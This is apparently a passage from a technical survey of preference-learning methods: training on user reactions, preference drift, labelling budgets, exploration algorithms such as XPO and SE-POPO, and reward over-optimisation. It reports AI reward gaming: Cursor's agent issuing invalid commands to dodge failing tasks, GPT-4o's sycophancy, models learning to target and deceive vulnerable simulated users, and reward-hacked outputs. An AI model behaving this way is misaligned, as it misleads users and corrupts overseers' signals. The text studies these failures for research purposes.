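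| Product | Signal | Time per update | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | User accepts or rejects a suggestion | 1.5–2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Cursor Composer | User's response to the agent's work | About 5 hours | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |
| Meta AI | Heart reaction | 1–2 days of training on 256 GPUs | 9.7% or 28% more hearts, depending on the weight given to them |

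Cursor Tab can show a suggestion or show nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so making one increases the expected reward only when p exceeds 25%.

Judging by the figures in the table, users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement comes mainly from removing suggestions they would have rejected. The training method needs responses from the current policy, so Cursor deploys each new version to users before computing the next update. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, which lets it gather enough data in a couple of hours, and few other products could do the same.

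Cursor trains on users' responses as they arrive. Meta instead fitted a reward model to past reactions, using a million messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart. The reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained, as in ordinary RLHF.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score predicted the change in the rate of hearts when users tried each version, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues then tested three policies on at least a million prompts each. Since about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, the 28% increase is roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

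### Why these signals are biased

This kind of feedback costs almost nothing per label and comes from the product's users. But the few users who react aren't typical, and their reactions may not mean what the developer assumes.

At Meta, hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Differences between topics do limited harm by themselves, because training compares responses to the same prompt. Features that attract reactions without making a response better are a more serious problem. For example, users often gave a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

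The policy trained with the highest weight on hearts used "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes repeated it over several turns to a user who wasn't leaving. Both heart-trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The average score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The heart model also scored valid refusals too low and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

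A missing reaction is also ambiguous, because most users never react even to a response they like. Han and colleagues nevertheless labelled every message without a heart as a negative example. Written replies are more informative but hard to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for implicit feedback in two large sets of chat logs and trained models on what users had asked for, such as clarification. This helped on MT-Bench's short questions but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones.

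A user may honestly like a confident plan today and regret following it next month. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given during a conversation therefore rewards immediate approval. Whether an edit is still in the codebase later is a better signal than whether the user accepted it.

User feedback can also reward manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Average ratings would not reveal this targeting, and a small random sample of conversations could easily miss it.

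Composer exploited gaps in Cursor's reward. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. It also avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers corrected both problems. They argue that such exploits are easier to notice with real users than in simulation, which is plausible for broken code but much less so for flattery.

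To avoid the problems in these cases, a developer can give user reactions a small weight relative to other rewards, as in Meta's more moderate policy, or count them only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, which Han and colleagues suggest as a next step. Paid raters can also judge a random sample of conversations, including those where the user didn't react, to show how much users who react differ from the rest.

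### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user ratings can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls its assessment early, so the case supports the view that user ratings were partly to blame but doesn't show how much they contributed.

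The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial measured this partly by thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed this. The company released the model anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

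In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Anyone training on user reactions should evaluate the result with a measure that doesn't depend on those reactions.

### When preferences change

A dataset can become outdated even if every label was right when it was collected. New regulations, a different group of users or a newly discovered fault can change which response is better. But people also contradict themselves when nothing has changed.

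Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people give different answers to the same moral question. They asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often on difficult cases. Models fitted to the least stable participants' choices made more errors, and these errors increased over time. Some participants began to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random.

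The same design works when a developer collects labels in rounds. The developer can have the same raters repeat 100 comparisons within a session and again in every later round. If the raters reverse 12% of their choices both within a session and after six months, the reversals are probably noise. If they reverse 25% after six months, their preferences or the guidelines have probably changed.

When preferences have changed, older labels should count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO, which multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

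γ^(T − t − 1),

where t is the time step at which the rater gave the label, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent labels, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. At γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

To test it, they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and, partway through, switched the reward model that supplied the labels. When the switch came at step 81, only 20% of the labels reflected the new preferences, but with γ at 0.95 those labels had about 65% of the total weight. Llama-2-7B trained this way predicted the new preferences up to about 20 points more accurately than with ordinary DPO. The methods did about equally well when at most 70% of the preferences differed between the two reward models, or when the reward model didn't change.

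The experiments simulated the change and measured only how accurately the policy ranked stored pairs, which is a poor guide to the quality of what it writes. Discounting also discards information. In Son and colleagues' theory, halving the bound on lost reward takes 16 times as many comparisons when preferences drift, but only four times as many under standard results for stable preferences. Recording the date of every label makes sense because it takes no extra effort, but discounting old labels makes sense only after repeated comparisons show a real change. If a new rule reverses one kind of judgement, relabelling the affected pairs is better than giving every old label less weight.

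### One purchase of 50,000 labels or five of 10,000

As an illustration, suppose a label costs $2, retraining and evaluating the models costs $5,000, and preparing and checking each batch costs $3,000. Raters produce 10,000 labels a week, and retraining takes another week.

| | One batch of 50,000 | Five batches of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Retraining and evaluation | $5,000 | $25,000 |
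| Preparation and quality control | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $108,000 | $140,000 |
| Time | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Labels on the starting model's responses | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Each additional round costs $8,000, the price of 4,000 labels. With a fixed budget of $108,000, two rounds would leave enough for 46,000 labels and five rounds for 34,000. Five rounds are therefore worthwhile only if their labels are on average about 1.5 times as useful as labels on the starting model's responses, while two rounds need labels that are 1.09 times as useful. Anthropic's controlled comparison suggests that newer labels are more useful but doesn't measure by how much. Asghari and colleagues studied that question with simulated raters.

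The cost of retraining can determine whether to use one batch or several rounds. If each retraining cost $30,000, one batch would cost $133,000 in total, while five rounds would cost $165,000 before any labelling. With two rounds, a $133,000 budget would still cover 33,500 labels.

Raters can avoid much of the delay by comparing responses from the previous policy while the next one trains, which shortens five rounds to six weeks. The first two batches then come from the starting model, and each later batch comes from a policy trained on one fewer batch than if raters had waited.

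Quality control takes more work when a developer collects feedback in rounds, because it has to check each batch and keep the raters' standards consistent as people leave and join. But mistakes do less damage. Anthropic collected 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from its initial model using instructions it later wanted to change. If it had started with a batch of 10,000, it might have noticed the problem early enough to fix the instructions for the rest.

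Buying feedback in rounds also lets a developer stop when more feedback no longer helps. An existing dataset can serve as the first round, so the next purchase should be 10,000 comparisons of the current policy's responses. After retraining, the developer can have raters compare 1,000 pairs of responses, each with one from the old policy and one from the new. If the new policy wins 60% of these comparisons, another round is probably worth buying. A 51% win rate is within one standard error (1.6 points) of an even split, so the remaining money may be better spent on other prompts or clearer instructions for the raters.

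## Choosing which responses to compare

Developers collecting new preference labels usually sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy and have a rater compare them. Many of these labels add little because the reward model could already predict the rater's choice, and raters never see some good responses. Exploration means generating and comparing responses for the information they will provide, even if some turn out to be poor.

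### What the policy's own samples leave out

In the earlier three-response example, where most raters prefer A to B, the reference model writes C only once in 1,000 responses. Suppose C is the best response, but the first batch contains only A and B. With no evidence about C, the learner might score it the same as B. At β = 1, the updated policy writes C about once in 1,600 responses. At β = 0.1, it writes C only about once in 600,000, so raters will almost never see C in further samples.

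In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration because it relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses. They construct a problem with two responses in which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least an eighth of a point below the best policy for the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) comparisons. That is about 134,000 comparisons at β = 0.01 but only six at β = 0.05, so the theorem matters mainly when the penalty is very weak. The theorem is compatible with the fast convergence that Kim and colleagues prove for on-policy DPO, because their result requires a first batch large enough to overcome the starting model's poor coverage.

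### Uncertainty and optimism

Researchers can get more from each label by measuring how uncertain the reward model is about each pair. They commonly train an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random weights, and see where the models' predictions disagree. The table shows what four such models might predict for three pairs of explanations of the tides.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Variance |
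|---|---|---|
| A clear explanation and one full of jargon | 94%, 96%, 95%, 95% | 0.00005 |
| Two paraphrases of the same text | 49%, 51%, 50%, 50% | 0.00005 |
| A bathtub analogy and a story about the Moon | 15%, 80%, 35%, 90% | 0.096 |

The models already rank the first pair correctly and with high confidence, so a label would add almost no information. The label for the paraphrases is unpredictable, but the models all give each response about a 50% chance of being preferred, so that label wouldn't help either. Only the third pair is worth labeling, because the models disagree about it. Uncertainty-guided selection sends raters the pairs on which the models disagree most, which are often different from the pairs predicted to be closest.

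Optimism is a rule for choosing what the policy writes by treating each response as if its reward were the highest value the data still allow. Suppose response A's reward is known to be close to 1, while response C's could be anywhere from −2 to 3. An optimistic policy writes C because its reward might be 3. If C's reward could only be between −2 and 0, the policy would not write C, because C could not beat A no matter how uncertain its reward was.

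Selection can only choose among responses that have already been generated. If the policy generates response C once in 600,000 samples, the most uncertain pair from 16 samples will almost never include it. Optimism can make the policy more likely to generate C.

### XPO

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, makes two changes to online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other, y′. After a rater has compared them, the next policy minimises

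Σ L_DPO + α Σ log π(y′|x),

where both sums run over all comparisons so far and α sets the strength of exploration. The added term rewards the policy for giving less probability to the responses that the reference model wrote.

In the example, those responses are nearly all A or B. The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between A and B, so the added term can move probability from both to C. The result resembles policy Q, which fitted the stored comparisons while writing C 90% of the time. Q was dangerous in offline training because nobody would ever check C, but with XPO a rater compares C with A or B in the next round. If the rater prefers C, the policy has learned to write a better response. Otherwise, the DPO loss pushes C's probability back down.

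The partition function Z(x) shows why this is a form of optimism. The best policy's implicit reward for a response is the true reward minus β log Z(x), and β log Z(x) is the highest value any policy can reach on that prompt. Lowering the implicit rewards of A and B equally doesn't change the predicted preference between them, but it implies a larger Z(x), so the policy behaves as if some response were better than those already compared.

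XPO does the opposite of pessimistic methods such as χPO, which avoid C until someone has compared it. Pessimism suits a developer who can't buy new labels. Running XPO with a judge fitted to the old comparisons would be risky, because it would steer the policy towards the responses that those comparisons cover least.

After T comparisons, and leaving out logarithmic factors in T, XPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

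(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log|Π| / T).

R is the range of the true rewards, V limits the size of the implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C_cov measures coverage by the best possible source of data instead of by the reference model. In the two-response problem, C_cov is at most 2 no matter how rarely the reference model generates the better response, because a source that generated each response half the time would cover both. The bound has no factor that grows exponentially as β falls, so XPO avoids the failure that Xie and colleagues prove for online DPO.

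The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a set of candidate policies that includes the best one, and an optimiser that finds the minimum of the loss. The last assumption is doubtful because the added term makes the loss non-convex even for simple models. Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to become harder as β shrinks, which is when exploration is most needed.

The XPO experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a preference model supplying the labels. XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the exploration term, and scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9. Changing the random seed can move these results by 3 or 4 points, so the test does not establish that exploration helped.

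### Weak opponents and the reward range

The factor e^(2R) in the bound is about 22,000 when rewards range over 5 points. Since the shortfall falls with the square root of T, offsetting that factor would take nearly 500 million (22,000 squared) times as many labels. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this exponential growth with the reward range depends on which response serves as the opponent. Xie and colleagues had regarded it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

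Suppose two responses score 5 and 6 points above a typical response from the reference model, so they beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 4,100 comparisons in total. If raters compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. With scores of 10 and 11, comparing each response with the typical one takes about 600,000 comparisons, while comparing the two directly still takes about 15. Large score differences are common in practice, because a correct answer to a factual question should beat a wrong one almost every time.

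XPO therefore has a weakness when the reference model is much worse than the current policy. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the fixed opponent with one that improves in stages.

1. Use the reference model as the first opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, have raters compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. After each round, update the policy with the DPO loss and an exploration bonus.
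3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent, and repeat step 2 with a policy that starts again from the reference model.

The bonus rewards policies predicted to beat the opponent, whereas XPO's term rewards a high predicted value. A predicted win rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bonus encourages less exploration once the policy is predicted to win almost every time. In the version Chen and colleagues ran, the bonus for each opponent response y′ is α · σ(−β log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)]), which can be computed without additional samples from the policy.

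If the best response beats the opponent nearly every time, a policy that has learned to win nearly as often must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. So about R stages are enough to produce a strong opponent. The number of labels then grows with R⁷/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall, instead of exponentially with R. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is a linear function of known features, though Chen and colleagues extend it to a more general setting.

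Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that having the current policy write both responses can fail too. They analyse VPO, a method that adds optimism to online training but measures it relative to a fixed baseline policy. In their example, the best response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the first comparison leaves out the best response, VPO assigns high scores to the other two and keeps comparing them with each other. These comparisons provide no information about the best response. When the largest allowed reward is 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds.

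They address this by sampling one response from the current policy and the other from the previous policy, and by measuring optimism relative to the latest policy. They prove that the total loss during training then grows only polynomially with the reward range and the other parameters. But one of those parameters is the number of possible responses, which for text is far too large for the bound to be useful in practice, and the proof covers only a single prompt. The sampling rule is still easy to use, and it resembles Meta's practice with Llama 2.

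Chen and colleagues compared iterative DPO, XPO and SE-POPO over three rounds, again with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model as the rater. The first column gives win rates according to the same reward model.

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

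Chen and colleagues describe SE-POPO's margin as large, but it is only 1 point over DPO on held-out prompts, where the rater and the evaluator are the same. XPO's 2-point lead on AlpacaEval matches its lead in the original experiment, which is weak evidence that the effect is real. Both exploratory methods also produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's, probably because lowering the probability of the opponent's responses favours longer ones.

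A separate test of the opponent supported the theory more clearly. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of iterative DPO. The first compared two responses from the current policy, and the second compared one response from the current policy with one from the starting model. After three rounds, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, and the second beat it 89.4% of the time. In the second version, the distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds, because the policy had learned to beat the starting model and could learn little more from it.

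### Beginning with stored comparisons

Both XPO and SE-POPO begin with no comparisons. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer who already has a dataset can use it to reduce the exploration still needed. The paper's method, HPO, is unrelated to HyPO, which samples new responses without labels. Each round of HPO has four steps.

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt and a sampling policy, built from earlier policies, writes the other. A rater compares them.
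2. Draw γ comparisons at random from the stored dataset and add them to all the new comparisons collected so far.
3. Draw extra responses from the sampling policy for the exploration term.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on the combined comparisons, plus XPO's term on the extra responses.

With γ = 0, HPO does not use the stored data and reduces to XPO. A very large γ ties the policy to the old comparisons and discourages exploration. In the theory, γ is proportional to the planned number of new comparisons, so a developer buying 10,000 labels might set γ to about 10,000.

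Bose and colleagues show what the stored data save in a model where rewards are linear in d features. Suppose the stored pairs vary widely in tone and length but hardly at all in technical depth. New comparisons then need to settle only how much depth matters. If k is the number of directions that the stored data leave poorly covered, HPO's shortfall is at most proportional to

R · e^(2R) · √(d · k / T).

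In the worst case, methods that use only stored or only new comparisons have a shortfall of at least about √(d²/T) with T labels, where d is the number of features. If d is 100 and the stored data cover k = 20 of those features poorly, replacing d² with d · k cuts the number of new labels needed by a factor of five. None of the stored responses has to be good, but they must vary in the relevant features. HPO's requirement is therefore weaker than the single-policy coverage that pessimistic offline methods need.

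HPO's bound relies on XPO's assumptions and keeps XPO's factor that is exponential in the reward range, which the lower bounds for the other methods don't have. HPO's proven advantage therefore applies only when the reward range is small. An obvious next step is to combine stored comparisons with an opponent that improves.

Bose and colleagues tested HPO on a simulated problem with 500 possible responses, a 100-dimensional reward function and 500 stored comparisons. Offline methods did poorly with only the stored data. With the same total number of comparisons, including the stored ones, HPO came closer to the best policy than purely offline or purely online methods. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show how many comparisons HPO would save with text.

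### A set of comparisons designed in advance

Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch consists of responses from the current policy, and the other half is drawn from a distribution over prompts and responses computed before training. This distribution is an optimal design, which in statistics means a choice of measurements that makes the resulting estimates as precise as possible. Here it minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response's reward.

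If explanations of the tides differ only in how many examples they contain, from zero to ten, and the reward is linear in that number, the design uses only explanations with zero or ten examples. Comparing these gives a more precise estimate of an example's value than comparing explanations with four and five. When responses differ in many features, the design spreads its samples to test every combination of features.

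In the first round, the designed half of the batch prevents large errors about responses that the starting model rarely writes, so the updated policy has good coverage. In the second round, the other half, sampled from that updated policy, improves the estimates where they matter most. The number of labels needed for an error of ε grows with dR²/ε², where d is the number of features and R here is the distance between the starting and target policies. The starting model's coverage doesn't appear in this formula, whereas ordinary on-policy DPO has to overcome poor coverage in its first batch.

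This design is hard to use with a real language model because it requires a known list of features for every possible response and a separate calculation for every prompt. It also requires producing the selected responses, including kinds that the model almost never writes. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the calculation for every prompt can be avoided, and they do not test this sampler in their language-model experiments. A developer could approximate it by generating many responses under varied instructions, using a reward model's internal vectors as features, and choosing a set whose features vary in as many directions as possible. The guarantee would not apply to this approximation, but raters would see more than the policy's usual responses.

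### Google DeepMind's test with simulated raters

Asghari and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, comparing four regimes on a 9-billion-parameter language model from Google's Gemma family. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. They collected one comparison per training prompt, in batches of 64. All the labels came from their Gemini-based simulator of human raters, which was trained on real human feedback.

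| Regime | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent to the simulator | When the policy is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random samples | After all the labels |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous period | Two random samples | After every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start |
| Online | Current policy | Two chosen at random from 16 | After every 64 labels |
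| Information-directed | Current policy | The most uncertain pair among 16 | After every 64 labels |

All four use a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the new comparisons, as online DPO does. This improved on the offline regime but fell well short of online training with a reward model.

### The update rule and the selection rule

For a response y and a rival y′, the policy's weights θ change in the direction

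(p − ½ + ε) ∇ log π(y|x) − β ∇ KL(π_anchor ‖ π).

Here p is the reward model's predicted probability that y beats y′, and π_anchor is a slow-moving average of past versions of the policy. The method applies the rule to each pair in both orders, so if p is 0.9 and ε is zero, the preferred response gets a push of +0.4 and the other gets −0.4.

Without ε, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate limited both the damage and the gains. The team solved this by making ε a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. With ε at 0.05, for example, the two pushes would become +0.45 and −0.35, so the pair as a whole would gain support.

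Asghari and colleagues demonstrate the effect but do not explain it. A constant push would cancel out on average with ordinary samples from the current policy. But the team samples each token from only the five most likely, so an upward push moves probability away from unlikely tokens. This may prevent the policy from drifting into text that nobody has compared. The KL penalty offers less protection against this drift because its anchor moves with the policy.

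The information-directed regime uses an ensemble to choose each pair of responses. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model. These networks share the model's main layers and increase its size by less than 5%. Each batch then goes through four steps.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the 100 networks predict the winner of all 120 possible pairs. The pair whose predictions have the highest variance goes to the simulator.
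3. The reward model and the small networks learn from the 64 choices.
4. The policy learns from the labelled pairs and from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It also trains on 64 further prompts for which the reward model is the only judge.

The method therefore combines new labels with a judge that keeps learning. One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least uncertain pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most uncertain pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a choice between these two shows which answer raters accept.

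### Ten times fewer labels, and a projected thousand

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that the offline regime reached with 200,000. At $2 a label, that would save about $360,000, but it would mean waiting more than 300 times for raters to finish a batch of 64.

This result is more convincing in one respect because the simulator is much larger than the policy and its choices are hard to imitate. But those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward models in training assume, whereas real raters disagree in consistent ways, get tired and sometimes misread instructions. With real raters, an ensemble might request many labels for pairs on which they disagree, where more labels would not produce agreement. Nobody has shown that the tenfold saving holds with people.

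Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with the offline regime, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each regime's win rate w after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. The curve assumes that every regime approaches a 100% win rate if it gets enough labels. Small changes in b have enormous effects. Halving the remaining losses takes 1,024 times as many labels if b is 0.10, but only about 320 times as many if b is 0.12. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so a billion labels lies 5,000 times beyond the range it could test. The tenfold gain is a measurement within the simulation, whereas the thousandfold gain depends on the curve.

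### How much comes from selection?

The tenfold figure combines the effects of collecting labels online and choosing which pairs to label. Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training, even though they picked pairs at random, and information-directed exploration did better still. Asghari and colleagues report a ratio only for the full method, so it can't be used to estimate how much selection alone would save.

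Comparing the online and information-directed regimes is the fairest way to judge the effect of selection. Both update equally often and train the policy in much the same way, but the online regime sends the simulator a random pair of responses, while the information-directed regime sends the most uncertain pair. Their reward models also have different output layers, though the team found that the more complex layer did not help the other regimes.

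The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret because the two regimes differ in three ways. Online training uses labels on the current policy's responses, adds the affirmative nudge, and trains on the best and worst of 16 responses instead of random pairs. A developer could add the nudge and the best-and-worst selection to offline training without buying more labels, so part of the saving credited to online feedback may come from better policy optimisation.

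*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) casts doubt on the value of selecting pairs in online DPO. It compares random pairs with an uncertainty-based method called Active Preference Learning, using the same number of labels for each, and concludes that random choice is a strong baseline. But the final step of Active Preference Learning picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which are the pairs whose order the policy is most confident about, whereas Asghari and colleagues pick the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees. The two findings are therefore compatible, and whether selection is worthwhile may depend on how uncertainty is measured.

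A developer can test whether selecting uncertain pairs helps when it next buys 10,000 labels. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. Raters then judge a random pair for half of the prompts and the most uncertain pair for the other half. The developer trains one reward model on the old labels plus the random pairs, and another on the old labels plus the selected pairs. It then tests both models on a separate set of random pairs, because selected pairs are harder to predict and would make either model look less accurate. If 1,000 test pairs show no clear difference, the developer should train a policy with each reward model and have raters compare the two policies before paying for selection again.

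## Detecting over-optimisation and bad labels

Every method described so far trains the policy against a stand-in for the raters, which may be a reward model, a language model acting as judge or DPO's implicit reward. At first, quality rises with the stand-in's score. If training goes on long enough, quality levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. A plot of the score alone cannot show this.

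### How a fixed judge fails

Any judge makes some random errors. Training that favours high-scoring responses also favours those the judge happened to overrate, so quality rises by less than the score. If the errors have half the variance of true quality and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings two thirds of a point of quality.

Quality falls when the policy starts writing responses unlike any the judge was trained on. Suppose longer explanations in the human comparisons were nearly always better because the short ones left things out. The judge learns to reward length, and it keeps doing so when the policy writes explanations three times as long as any the raters saw.

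Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute most of the decline they measured to this second kind of error. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the raters. They fitted smaller reward models to its labels, trained policies against those, and used the large model to measure true quality. With PPO, quality relative to the starting model followed the curve

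R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the judge. As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, which is a divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
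| 150 | 12.2 | −0.03 |

At 150 nats the policy is slightly worse than the model it started from, although the judge's score would still be rising roughly in proportion to d. Quality is within 5% of its peak between 10 and 35 nats, so stopping a little early barely reduces it.

Larger reward models had a smaller b but almost the same a. In the example, reducing b to 0.3 would move the peak to 106 nats and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1. Training on more labels also helped, but repeating the same labels for four epochs did not. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

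Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It slowed how fast the policy diverged but did not improve the policy's quality at any given divergence. They caution that this may depend on their settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that a standard reward model gave better results when an over-optimisation detector decided when to stop training than when training relied on a KL penalty.

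How far a model can safely diverge from the original depends on the method. Picking the best of 1,000 responses produces a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats, whereas PPO needs a much larger divergence for a similar gain. A developer therefore has to find the divergence at which quality peaks for each training method and judge.

More labels of the same kind raise the peak only a little. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, K or ln M, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises ln M from 9.2 to 11.5, which increases the best attainable gain by only 12%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without information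 about quality, as when the starting model writes every response. The result is therefore a reason to expect little from more labels on that model's responses, but it doesn't cover labels on the responses of an improving policy.

### Offline training has the same problem

DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The results fitted Gao and colleagues' curve well, even though that curve came from training against a reward model. Tang and colleagues also saw win rates rise and then fall in both offline and online runs.

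The decline often began within the first epoch. With a weak KL penalty, the best checkpoint typically came after training on only a quarter of the data. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, was less prone to over-optimisation than the smallest, and with IPO it showed hardly any. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the decline.

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was useful for detecting over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between that accuracy and the win rate. Someone training with DPO should therefore save a checkpoint every quarter of an epoch and compare the checkpoints' outputs.

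### What refitting the judge achieves

If the judge fails because the policy has moved, an obvious remedy is to refit it on the policy's new responses. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve if a and b stayed the same in every round and the distances d added up. After k rounds, quality would be

R(d) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k),

which has a peak k times as high as one round's. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds would reach 7.2 instead of 1.8.

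In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small policy, using a larger reward model to supply new labels each round. In the first round, true reward turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, including when the policy's reward model was trained only on the latest labels. There were no more of these than in the first round, so the newer labels helped even without an increase in number. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better still, but gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

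Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round gave the most reliable results. A policy that continued from the previous round and over-optimised again in the second round never recovered, while a comparable policy that restarted each time improved with every round.

Refitting without new human labels has worked less well. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling replies and short stories. The judge's score rose throughout, but the model's score on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, and its score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

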